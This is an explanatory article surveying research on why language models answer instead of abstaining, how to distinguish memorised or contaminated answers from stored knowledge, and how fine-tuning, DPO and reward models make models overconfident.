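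Ferrando and colleagues trained the autoencoders on the base model, but altering the components they found also changed whether the fine-tuned chat model refused to answer. They conclude that chat training has probably repurposed an existing mechanism. They also found that the components disrupt the attention heads that normally carry a person's or film's attributes forward to the point where the model produces its answer.

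This would help explain the TriviaQA control. When the "I don't know" targets are assigned to unfamiliar questions, training can teach the model to abstain using a signal that the base model already has, but no such signal predicts randomly assigned targets.

Anthropic's 2025 study of the circuits inside one of its models had a similar result. According to Naru News' *If AI doesn't know, why won't it just say “I don't know”?* (2026), a circuit for "I don't know" was on by default, and a signal for familiar names switched it off. The signal could misfire when a name was familiar but the model lacked the answer, and the model then made one up.

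Whether a model recognises a name is only a rough guide to whether it knows a particular fact about that person. Under this mechanism, a model should abstain when asked about Edda Malmqvist, a name it has barely seen. It is more likely to invent an answer when asked who Linnaeus's first landlord in Uppsala was, because Linnaeus's name is very familiar. A model may also abstain when it has stored the fact the user wants, because it hardly recognises the person's name.

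### How often do current models abstain?

In November 2025, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis introduced a test of factual knowledge on which all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (*AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The test's net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions don't affect it.

The strongest models now do much better, but many still answer when they should abstain. The figures below for the Claude Fable models combine a September 2026 comparison by Artificial Analysis (2026) with the early December standings in its *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some are calculated from the published scores.

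| Model, at maximum effort | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Wrong answers as a share of all that were not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 22% | 13% | 64% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (revised test) | 79% | about 12% | about 9% | about 57% |

The revised test leaves out questions that had become too easy, so Fable 5.2's improvement is probably larger than it looks. Even so, when Fable 5.2 doesn't give the right answer, it gives a wrong one more often than it abstains.

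Whether Fable 5.1 scores better than Fable 5 depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. Right and wrong answers both rose by about 1.8 percentage points, so the net score stayed level. The additional answers were in effect right half the time, which is the break-even point when a wrong answer loses as many points as a right answer gains. Under the +2 and −3 rewards in Kang and colleagues' experiment, Fable 5.1 would have scored lower than Fable 5. Anthropic reports the same pattern for its Mythos 5.1 model, which abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right and more wrong answers.

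Artificial Analysis calls the last column of the table the hallucination rate. It can be high for a model that makes few mistakes overall, because the rate leaves out the questions the model gets right. It can also be low for a model that knows very little. LFM3-1.7B, a small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of 0.

Developers can lower the rate without making a model less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that it was 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, which was no less accurate. The lowest rate in the December standings is 4%, which Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon both reach at certain effort settings. At those settings, they almost always abstain or give a partial answer when they don't have the right one. Such large differences between leading models suggest that a high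 rate comes more from how developers train a model than from a general inability to abstain.

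## How can we tell a copied pattern from stored knowledge?

A right answer usually suggests that a model knows something, but it can also come from a copied pattern. Copied patterns have two main sources. The first is contamination, which occurs when the pretraining data includes a public test's questions and answers. The model may then answer a question correctly in its original wording but fail when it is reworded. The second is post-training, which teaches the model response templates, the set sentences and forms of answer that it may reproduce where they don't fit.

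*Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) describes a copied response in OLMo 2 13B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The model gave August 2023 as its knowledge cutoff, although its pretraining text ended in December 2022. The false date appeared in its post-training examples. Ai2 then removed such dates from the post-training data of the larger 32B model.

A more useful test than asking whether an answer is "memorised" is to check whether it stays the same when the prompt changes in ways that don't affect the fact. Asking about memorisation doesn't help much because recalling a fact is also a kind of memory.

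### Editing the question

Suppose a model correctly answers that Linnaeus was born in Råshult. A researcher can edit the question in two ways:

| Question | Right answer |
|---|---|
| Where was Linnaeus born? | Råshult |
| Name the village that was Linnaeus's birthplace. | Råshult |
| Where was Linnaeus buried? | Uppsala |

The second question rephrases the first, while the third changes one word of the first so that it asks for a different fact. A model that has linked "Råshult" to the original wording will tend to fail the second question and answer "Råshult" to the third. If it answers "Råshult" to all three, it has probably linked the man to the village but isn't using the rest of the question.

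Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, made both kinds of edit to grade-school maths problems. They chose problems that a model had solved without writing out any reasoning, since it might have memorised the answers. They either changed one number, which should change the answer, or reworded the problem. The table shows the English results for three model sizes, with ten attempts per problem.

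| Model size | Old answer after a number changed, no reasoning | Old answer, with reasoning | Right answer after rewording, no reasoning | Right answer, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31% | 25% | 70% | 100% |
| 14B | 27% | 16% | 86% | 100% |
| 32B | 32% | 20% | 81% | 99% |

The models seem to have worked out most of the answers, but in up to a third of cases they still gave the answer to the original problem. Some of those repeats were correct, because about 10% of the number changes didn't affect the answer. The results for reworded problems also make the models look a little more fragile than they are, because the researchers selected problems that each model had solved at least once in ten attempts, and some of those successes were probably luck. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026) avoids faulty edits in logic questions by translating each question into formal logic, where a solver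 can check whether an edit changes the answer.

In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, M and Karmakar (2026) tested six models on 100 questions from the MMLU exam. GPT-4o wrote two versions of each question, one reworded and one with a key name replaced by a description. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the original questions to 56.4% on the reworded ones and 54.5% on those with descriptions. M and Karmakar take this as evidence that the models rely partly on familiar wording.

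The evidence is weaker than it looks. There were only about 17 questions per subject, so the largest drop, 19.8 points in both law and ethics, amounts to three or four questions per model. The averages for accuracy on the original questions also conflict (61.5% over models, 66.0% over subjects), so the drop for descriptions could be 7.0 or 11.5 points. GPT-4o, which wrote the new versions, scored 8.9 points higher on its rewordings than on the originals.

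Replacing a name with a description can also make a question harder. "Where was the author of *Systema Naturae* born?" has the same answer as the first question about Linnaeus, but the model must first identify the author. The experiments on two-step questions showed that a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them.

Even a faithful rewording can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to contamination. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question, using two automatic checks to screen for changes in meaning. Average accuracy usually moved by no more than 5 points, but individual results were much less stable. On TruthfulQA, GPT-3.5 got 52.3% of the questions right in their original wording and 52.7% when the researchers took its most common result across all wordings. But the two results differed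 on 16.5% of the questions. Gains and losses nearly cancelled out, and memorising a question can't easily explain why a model answers it correctly only after a rewording.

One changed answer is therefore poor evidence of contamination, but a consistent fall in accuracy is better evidence if the rewordings keep the questions' meaning. *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (Navarro Carranza, 2025) found drops of 6–10 points for two small models on school science questions, but some of the rewordings had added or omitted information.

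Seeing a text in pretraining doesn't always help a model, either. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs*, Lithgow-Serrano, Kanjirangat and Antonucci (2025) tested six models trained on The Pile, a public collection of text, and one that was not. The models classified sentences from medical abstracts by the kind of causal claim they made, if any. Half of the original sentences were in The Pile, and half came from abstracts published after the models were trained. The models trained on The Pile differed in accuracy by less than 1.5 points between the two halves, and they answered no more consistently across rewordings of the sentences they had seen than across rewordings of the new ones. Asked to choose between an original sentence and its paraphrases, these models picked the original 24.8% of the time, about the rate expected by chance.

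Contamination may still be harmful despite this result. The models trained on The Pile classified only 17–25% of the sentences correctly, no better than guessing among four options, so they may have been unable to benefit from familiar text. Lithgow-Serrano and colleagues also point out that a model may need more than 100 exposures to a text to memorise it reliably. Exposure and memorisation therefore need to be tested separately.

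### Familiar problems and judgements of ability

Familiarity might also affect whether a model thinks it can solve a problem. Kale and Nadadur (2025), in *Mirage of Mastery*, had four models write tasks in science, technology, engineering and medicine that they were confident they could solve, then confirm this in a separate step. The researchers replaced technical terms with equivalent ones, translated the instructions into German, Spanish or French, and changed the numbers by about 15%. Each model then had to solve the altered tasks or declare them infeasible. The main score is:

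MIRAGE = average over the original tasks of (altered versions declared infeasible ÷ all altered versions)

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each rejected 79% of the altered versions of tasks they had said they could do, Mistral Large rejected 58%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected 46%. Kale and Nadadur conclude that the models' claims reflected familiarity with the original problems rather than an ability to solve problems of that kind.

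The edits may have made some tasks impossible, though, because changing every number by 15% could make a set of measurements inconsistent. The researchers checked only about 10% of the tasks by hand. Each model also had only 34 original tasks per field. The scores show that the models' judgements were unstable, but not that memorisation was the cause.

### Keeping the template but breaking the meaning

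A researcher can test whether a model is copying a pattern by keeping the grammatical form of a question and removing its meaning. Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) report in *Learning the Wrong Lessons* that a model answered "France" when asked "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", a meaningless sentence with the same sequence of parts of speech as "Where is Paris located?"

They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from several subject areas, with a different sentence template for each kind of fact. In the test, they edited the usual template or replaced it with one from another area. The examples below show the edits, with percentages for the 13B model.

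| Edit | Example | Accuracy with the usual template | Accuracy with another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Where is Paris located? | 94% | 40% |
| Synonyms | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 93% | 42% |
| Antonyms | Where is Paris undefined? | 93% | 56% |
| Random words | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 13% | 24% |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 84% | 50% |

Substituting antonyms hardly affected accuracy, but using another area's template cut it by more than half when the wording was otherwise intact, so the model was clearly using the template. But the training sentences were deliberately vague, for example describing a place only as having "a fundamental association" with a country. The template was often the only clue to which fact the model should give, so relying on it was a sensible way to do the task. The low accuracy with random words also suggests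 that the "clouded" example is unusual.

Results for models without this training were mixed. On a tweet sentiment task, OLMo 2 7B's accuracy with synonyms fell from 85% to 48% when the template came from another domain. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% with both templates.

### Comparing base and fine-tuned models token by token

Edits can reveal a dependence on wording, but they don't show which stage of training produced it. In *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 base models with fine-tuned versions to look for the effect of instruction data. They used Lin and colleagues' token-by-token method, calling a token "marginal" if the base model ranked it second or third and "shifted" if the base model ranked it below third.

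The study compared full fine-tuning, which can change all the weights, with low-rank fine-tuning, or LoRA. LoRA keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A:

new weights = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, full fine-tuning can change about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, as in the study, B and A together contain only about 65,500.

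LoRA mostly changed the openings of sentences and stylistic words such as "However" and "typically". Full fine-tuning changed words of all kinds throughout the response. About 81% of the words that began with a shifted token also appeared in the instruction data, but this is weak evidence of copying because 52,000 examples will contain most common words.

The researchers therefore had four experts mark false or unhelpful phrases in the responses and look for related examples in the instruction data. The experts linked 87% of 1,000 such phrases to training examples about similar concepts for full fine-tuning, and 13.9% of 500 for LoRA. When asked about the largest and shortest words in English, one model copied parts of its answer from examples about the longest basketball tournament and the smallest atom.

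The models also copied the length of the example responses. After full fine-tuning on LIMA's long, detailed answers, a model often began with correct information and then added invented details to fill out the response. It invented less when Ghosh and colleagues used GPT-4 to shorten the training answers. A copied pattern can therefore lead a model to make false claims that appear in none of the examples.

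The two methods may differ less than these figures suggest. Both used the same learning rate, and LoRA usually needs a higher one, so the LoRA models may have learned less from the examples. The links to training examples depend on the experts' judgement, since nobody retrained the models without those examples.

Token comparisons can also miss copying and invention. The base model continues the fine-tuned model's text, so it may rank the rest of a copied phrase highly once the first few words are in place. And if both models would produce "Uppsala" as Edda Malmqvist's birthplace, the token counts as unshifted even though neither model has stored the answer.

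### Searching the training data for matching text

When developers publish their training data, researchers can search it directly. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a response with all the training data of an Olmo model, which is about 4.6 trillion tokens for OLMo 2 32B. The tool can find a phrase without reading every document because it uses an index of every position in the data, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows each position.

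For each position in the response, OLMoTrace finds the longest stretch of text that appears word for word in the training data. It discards stretches that lie inside longer ones and keeps those least likely to occur by chance, based on how common their tokens are. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each match and ranks them with BM25, a standard keyword-search score. The whole search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response.

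This is how Ai2 found the examples with the August 2023 date. But the paper warns users not to treat a matching document as the cause of an answer or as evidence that the answer is true. GeekWire, a technology news site, reports that Ai2 found the sum 36 + 59 and its answer several times in its training data. Anthropic had found that one of its own models worked out the same sum through a series of internal calculations. The two companies' models and data differ, but the example shows that a model may calculate an answer it could also have copied.

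Matches can also be irrelevant. When the programmer Simon Willison asked Olmo 3 for a conference biography, the model falsely said that he had co-founded Cohere and worked at Anthropic. OLMoTrace found phrases such as "is a software engineer and entrepreneur based in" in documents about other people (Willison, 2025, *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*). These matches may explain the biography's style, but not its false claims.

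A similar problem affects short answers that follow a long explanation. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found that 86% of the matched text in OLMo 2's answers to moral questions was in the reasoning and only about 1% was in the decision, which was much shorter.

Exact matching misses sources that express the same idea in other words. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that OLMoTrace often failed to rank the true source of longer snippets first after the variables were renamed. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) explains that the tool also merges overlapping matches, so a highlighted passage may not appear in full anywhere in the data.

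### Estimating the influence of an example

The most direct way to test whether a training example affected an answer is to retrain the model without it and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Retraining separately for each of billions of examples is impossible, so researchers estimate the result from gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, and each number describes how the training penalty would change if its weight increased slightly.

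Suppose a model has only two weights. The gradient for the answer under study is (3, 1), and those for training examples A and B are (2, 1) and (−1, 2). To measure similarity, multiply the matching numbers and add the results:

A: 3 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 7

B: 3 × (−1) + 1 × 2 = −1

With a learning rate of 0.01, one training step on A would lower the penalty for the answer by about 0.07, making the answer more likely. A step on B would raise the penalty by about 0.01. Gradient similarity therefore suggests that removing A would make the answer less likely. The same calculation works for any output, including a stated confidence.

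One small step is a poor substitute for retraining, because the other examples would also pull the weights towards different values. Influence functions include a correction for this:

influence = (gradient for the answer) × H⁻¹ × (gradient for the training example)

H, the Hessian, describes how the gradients change as the weights change. It is far too large to calculate for a language model, so researchers use approximations. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the penalty, but developers usually stop before that. If a hundred documents state a fact, removing one may make no difference, even though the model learned the fact from them as a group.

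Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the estimates by retraining small models without the sentences that supported particular facts, such as those that mention both Warsaw and Poland. They selected the facts that only the model trained on the full data had learned, then checked whether three methods could find the supporting sentences.

Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three methods. Even with the best method, at most 35% of the ten highest-ranked sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, and only 26% did for a model trained on Wikipedia. Many of the other highly ranked sentences mentioned just one of the two names. They may have influenced the model by making that name more likely in general, so they were not necessarily all errors. But a researcher looking for the source of a fact would usually get sentences that don't state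 it.

Earlier work also gives reasons for caution about influence functions. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that they performed poorly on several tasks. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) found that BM25 keyword search beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses to them on others. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) notes that influence functions use only the final model, so they can miss what an example did earlier in training. This limitation matters when a fact came from pretraining and the sentence that states it came from fine-tuning.

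### When the training data are closed

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outside researchers have to look for indirect signs of contamination. M and Karmakar tried two methods on 513 MMLU questions. First, they searched the web for each question and flagged it if the results contained the right answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. This flagged 13.8%.

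In the second method, the models had to fill in either a hidden wrong answer option or a hidden word in the question. The method flagged a question if a model recovered the exact word or at least half of the option, which happened for 72.5% of questions on average.

The true rate of contamination could lie outside this range. A web search can miss copies of a question, and a question that is online may not be in a model's training data. The second method probably flags too many questions, because language models can often guess a missing word from its context. Reproducing a wrong option exactly is stronger evidence of contamination, and the models did this for 14.2% of the questions on average. But some options are easy to guess, such as the missing number in a regular series.

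These methods are more informative when combined with edits to the question. Suppose a closed model answers a question correctly but fails most of ten carefully checked rewordings, repeats its old answer when the meaning changes, and can reproduce a long, unusual wrong option word for word. Contamination is then the most likely explanation. If the model instead answers the rewordings correctly and changes its answer when the meaning changes, it can use the fact beyond that one question, even if the question was in its training data.

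None of this identifies the document or the training stage responsible. If the developer has released the base model but not the data, researchers can narrow down the stage by giving the base and fine-tuned models the same edited questions, with a few examples in the prompt to help the base model answer. If only the fine-tuned model repeats its old answer when an edit changes the question's meaning, the pattern probably comes from post-training.

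## What does post-training do to a model's calibration?

When 70% of a base model's sampled answers to a question agree, the shared answer is often right about 70% of the time, although nobody trained the model for this. Post-training usually raises a model's confidence more than its accuracy, so the fine-tuned model is overconfident. The size of the effect depends on the kind of confidence measured and the task.

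### Why base models are often calibrated

Pretraining trains a model only to predict the next token, so it isn't obvious why its confidence in the meaning of a whole answer should match its accuracy. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley et al., 2025) proposes an explanation for confidence measured by sampling. The paper groups a model's sampled answers to a question by meaning. The model's confidence is the share of answers in the largest group, and the model counts as correct if that group's answer is right.

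Suppose a base model is miscalibrated in a simple way. On questions where the largest group has 70% of the samples, that group is right only 60% of the time. The model could lower its training penalty by making every answer in the largest group less likely. If it multiplies the probability of each of these answers by 0.643 and rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1, the group's share falls from 0.7 to 0.6. The part of the penalty that depends on the choice of group then changes as follows:

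before: −(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

after: −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.673

The improvement is small, but the model can make it without learning new facts. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that pretraining should already have made such an easy improvement, so a well-trained base model should have little of this miscalibration left.

The adjustment is easy only if the model can predict how its own answers will be distributed. Before it writes the first token, it has to predict, for example, that 70% of its answers to the question would agree. It doesn't have to predict whether that shared answer is right.

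Only one of the three steps in the argument has a full proof:

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| A model is calibrated over groups of answers exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. | Proved |
| Pretraining leaves no easily learned adjustment that would lower the penalty. | Conjectured, with support from a theorem about a simpler setting |
| The adjustments are easy to learn if the model can predict the distribution of its own answers. | Conjectured. The proof shows that a small addition to the network could make them, but not that training would find it. |

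The argument also depends on the test questions resembling the pretraining text. It therefore does not guarantee calibration on TruthfulQA, whose questions target common misconceptions that the text may repeat.

### Three predictions

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them in more than 650 evaluations of open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used two sets of maths problems and two of factual questions, put five worked examples in each prompt, and sampled 50 responses to every question.

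The first prediction was that base models would be calibrated when they answer directly. Nearly all of them were, whether they answered in a word or a full sentence. Models with fewer than a billion parameters were calibrated about as well as much larger ones. A small model gets more questions wrong, but its samples also agree with each other less often.

The second prediction was that preference optimisation and reinforcement learning could break calibration, because neither uses the next-token penalty that the proof depends on. Many fine-tuned models were miscalibrated, and most of these were overconfident. In a comparison of three versions of Mistral-7B, the version trained with DPO was much worse calibrated than either the base model or the version with only supervised fine-tuning. A model could still be calibrated after DPO, but the theory gives no reason to expect it.

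The third prediction was that the mechanism would fail with chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A model usually can't predict the distribution of its final answers before it has worked through the problem. As predicted, base models were poorly calibrated on maths problems when they reasoned first, although the same models were calibrated when they had to answer immediately.

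Here the base models were underconfident. Suppose 30 of 50 attempts reach the right answer and the other 20 contain various mistakes. The most common answer is right, but its confidence is only 0.6. If every question went this way, the model would have 100% accuracy and an ECE of 0.4. Results on GSM8K were close to this, since the most common answer was nearly always right but often had only a small lead. Fine-tuned models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on harder maths problems.

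To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers trained small LoRA adapters on Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of the model's own final answers. Calibration was better where the adapters learned to predict this well. This is a correlation, but it fits the theory better than a simple split between base and fine-tuned models would.

### How much worse calibration becomes

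Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured the change in answer probability on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. They tested six open models as base models, after post-training, and after post-training with a chat template. A chat template is the set of markers that divides a conversation into user and assistant turns. The table gives the ECE in each case.

| Model | Base | Fine-tuned, no chat template | Fine-tuned, with chat template |
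|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |
| **Average** | **0.062** | **0.193** | **0.220** |

On average, post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points and ECE by 13.1 points. The chat template added 1.1 points of accuracy and another 2.7 points of ECE. In all three families, the smaller model ended up worse calibrated than the larger one.

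The researchers write that they scored the probabilities of all four options, but their figures look more like scores for the chosen option alone. With the chat template, Gemma 3 4B was right 58% of the time and had a reported ECE of 0.42. If it had put all its probability on one option each time, its ECE would have been 0.42 for the chosen option alone and 0.21 over all four.

Base models were much less well calibrated when they had to state their confidence. The researchers presented each of the four options in turn as the answer and asked for a percentage. The base models' ECE ranged from 0.17 to 0.52, and after post-training with the chat template it ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This test is hard on a model that gives every option a high number, because three quarters of the options are wrong. A constant 90% would produce an ECE of 0.65. Still, the base models' good calibration is clearly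 mainly in their probabilities and doesn't carry over to the percentages they write. For this reason, some methods for correcting a fine-tuned model's confidence use the base model's probabilities.

### Answers presented as the model's own

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models assign more confidence to an answer when it appears in the assistant's turn, as if the model had written it, than when the same answer appears in the user's turn. They call this difference an "ownership bias".

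| How the model expressed confidence | Extra confidence in its "own" answer, six open models | Extra confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the answer is correct, P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| Words from "very low" to "very high", converted to numbers | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Only one of the four options can be correct, so a model's confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on the method, the average total was 198–315% for answers in the assistant's turn and 135–243% for answers in the user's turn. Similar gaps appeared on maths problems, TruthfulQA and a version of MMLU without answer options.

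Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would predict the opposite. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as evidence that the answer is correct. The wording of the prompts may also contribute. The confidence question referred to "your answer" in one prompt and "the answer" in the other, so the experiment changed more than the position of the text.

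Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered ECE by 10–26 points, depending on the method. But the models were overconfident nearly everywhere, so anything that lowered their confidence would have improved calibration. The result therefore doesn't show that a model becomes better at telling right answers from wrong ones when it treats them as someone else's.

### Errors held with near certainty

An average can hide the errors that matter most to a user or program that accepts every answer above a confidence cut-off. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the wrong answers that had a probability of at least 95%, measured as the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They gave five pairs of base and fine-tuned models 22,267 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, a set of factual questions about subjects that range from famous to obscure. The shares of confident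 answers that were wrong are calculated from their counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, fine-tuned | Increase | Share of confident answers that were wrong | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14× | 4% → 25% | 0.10 → 0.38 |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35× | 3% → 26% | 0.04 → 0.40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 16× | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10× | 3% → 11% | 0.02 → 0.26 |
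| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20× | 4% → 23% | 0.07 → 0.37 |

Confident wrong answers increased 10 to 35 times because fine-tuned models gave two to four times as many confident answers and got a larger share of them wrong. In a calibrated model, at most 5% of the answers given with 95% confidence or more should be wrong. All five base models met this standard, and none of the fine-tuned ones did.

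The exact multiples are uncertain because the paper's tables disagree. In a second table, on the effect of the chat template, Qwen3-8B makes 92 confident errors before post-training and 924 after, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. For Mistral-7B, the main results show accuracy falling from 52% to 42%, but a breakdown by dataset shows it rising on both datasets. Confident errors multiply in every version of the figures, so the increase itself is much better established than its size.

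Huang and colleagues also sampled ten new answers, at a temperature of 0.7, to each question that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence. The fine-tuned models kept giving the same false answer in 68.4% of cases. Much of this follows from selecting errors with high token probabilities. A three-token answer with a mean token probability of 0.95 has a probability of about 0.86 as a whole, and a temperature below 1 raises it further. Still, in practice, repeated sampling won't expose most of these errors. A measure of how much sampled answers differ in meaning separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models and only 0.51 in fine-tuned ones.

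The researchers conclude, as Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did on MMLU, that changes to the weights matter more than the chat template, but their own counts only partly support this. When they removed the template, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the base models, but about half of the increase disappeared for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama 3 8B. The prompts without the template also lacked the example questions given to the base models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the template's effect. Format may matter more for short written answers than for a choice among four letters.

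### Supervised fine-tuning

Huang and colleagues tested every stage of Tülu 3, a family of open models that Ai2 built on Llama 3.1 8B, because comparing only the base and final models can't show which stage damaged calibration. The last stage is reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

| Stage | Confident errors | Confident right answers, as a share of all questions | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
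|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 | 6.5% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 | 13.3% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 | 21.3% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning | 852 | 24.6% | 13% |

Supervised fine-tuning caused the largest relative increase in confident errors, about fourfold, and DPO added the most confident errors in absolute terms. Answers stayed about three tokens long at every stage, so changes in length can't explain the trend.

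Answer length did distort the results for a second family, based on Mistral-7B. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The supervised version had started to answer in full sentences, and ordinary words with many alternatives pulled its mean token probability below the 95% cut-off. At a cut-off of 80%, it made more confident errors than the base model.

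Supervised fine-tuning can harm calibration even though it uses the same penalty as pretraining. The theory by Nakkiran and colleagues predicts good calibration only on questions like those in the training data, and only if developers stop training before the penalty on new questions starts to rise. Image classifiers are often overconfident because developers keep training them past that point to gain accuracy. Fine-tuning a language model for too long on a small dataset can make it overconfident in the same way.

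Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Objective Fine-tuning*, found that this happens especially with examples the model can already answer. They used SliCK to sort questions from OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, into known and unknown ones. They then built six training sets of equal size, with the share of known questions rising from 0% to 100% in steps of 20 percentage points. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on each set and measured its answer probabilities on new questions from OpenBookQA and two other datasets.

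Calibration got worse as the share of known questions in the training data rose, and even the 4:1 mixture was worse than unknown questions alone. When the model trained on known questions, accuracy levelled off after about 200 steps while confidence kept climbing. Average confidence eventually passed 85% for both right and wrong answers. With unknown questions, accuracy and confidence rose together. After 600 steps, confidence also separated right from wrong answers better with unknown questions (AUROC 0.85) than with known ones (0.77). The researchers saw the same calibration pattern with three other models, with other datasets and when they trained all the weights.

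A likely reason is that the model's first choice is almost never wrong on a set of known questions. The penalty on such a set keeps falling as confidence approaches 100%, but new questions include many that the model can't answer. Each unknown question adds a case in which the model is penalised for confidence in a wrong option.

This creates a trade-off, because Gekhman and colleagues found that Unknown examples make a model forget facts it knew. A developer who removes unfamiliar facts to protect accuracy may make the model more overconfident. Removing familiar facts doesn't reliably improve calibration either. When Wang and colleagues deleted a quarter of the known examples, calibration improved on one dataset and got worse on another.

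All the models in these experiments had already been through post-training. The study therefore explains how further fine-tuning can damage calibration, but it doesn't measure what happens when a base model first becomes an assistant.

### Preference optimisation and reward models

DPO can raise confidence even when its training data contain no false statements. If raters always prefer the same response in a pair, the loss keeps falling as that response becomes more probable relative to the rejected one, no matter how large the ratio already is.

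Disagreement among raters does set a limit, but it can be a distant one. If they prefer response A to response B 70% of the time, the loss is lowest when:

σ(β × gap) = 0.7, so gap = 0.85 ÷ β

With β at 0.1, a common setting, the gap is about 8.5. Shifts are logarithms, so a gap of this size means the probability of A relative to B has grown nearly 5,000-fold. This change is spread over hundreds of tokens in a long response, but it can fall almost entirely on the first word or two of a short factual answer. The 70% measures how often raters liked a response, which may differ from how often it was true.

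Huang and colleagues tested the effect by applying DPO to a fine-tuned Mistral-7B for ten epochs. Confident errors rose from 1,630 after the first epoch to 2,409 after the eighth, while accuracy fell from 47.6% to 43.8%. When they capped the gap, the model made 1,559 confident errors after eight epochs and kept its accuracy. This is good evidence that growing gaps can cause confident errors. But the first epoch added only 15 confident errors to the initial 1,615, and Qwen3-8B showed no comparable growth under DPO. The damage seems to depend on how long developers train and which model they start from.

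Preference optimisation also changes stated confidence. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after multiple-choice questions about common knowledge. Models with only supervised fine-tuning gave a range of scores. Versions also trained with DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, gave mostly high scores.

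To find out why, the researchers took pairs of responses from RewardBench, a test for reward models, and attached confidence scores at random. Given two copies of the same response, one with a confidence score of 7 to 10 and the other with a score of 0 to 3, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, even when people had rejected the response. When good responses carried low confidence scores and bad ones carried high scores, the reward models gave the bad response a higher reward much more often than they did without the scores.

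This bias could teach a model to claim high confidence, but the model was never asked for a confidence score during the study's standard PPO training, so the rewards could not have favoured high scores directly. The model may have learned a general preference for assured wording and applied it to confidence scores.

The researchers then retrained the reward model to reward high confidence scores on good responses and low ones on bad responses, and added requests for confidence to the training prompts. On GSM8K, the resulting Llama 3 8B model had an ECE 6.4 points lower than with standard PPO and an accuracy 2.7 points higher. A version trained with the same prompts but the original reward model was worse calibrated. How the reward model scores confidence therefore affects the confidence the trained model states, even if it doesn't account for all of the model's overconfidence.

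### Do the studies agree?

The studies blame different stages partly because they measure different kinds of confidence:

| Study | Confidence measured | Main cause of overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Sampled | Preference optimisation and reinforcement learning |
| Huang and colleagues | Answer probability | Every stage, with DPO as a strong amplifier |
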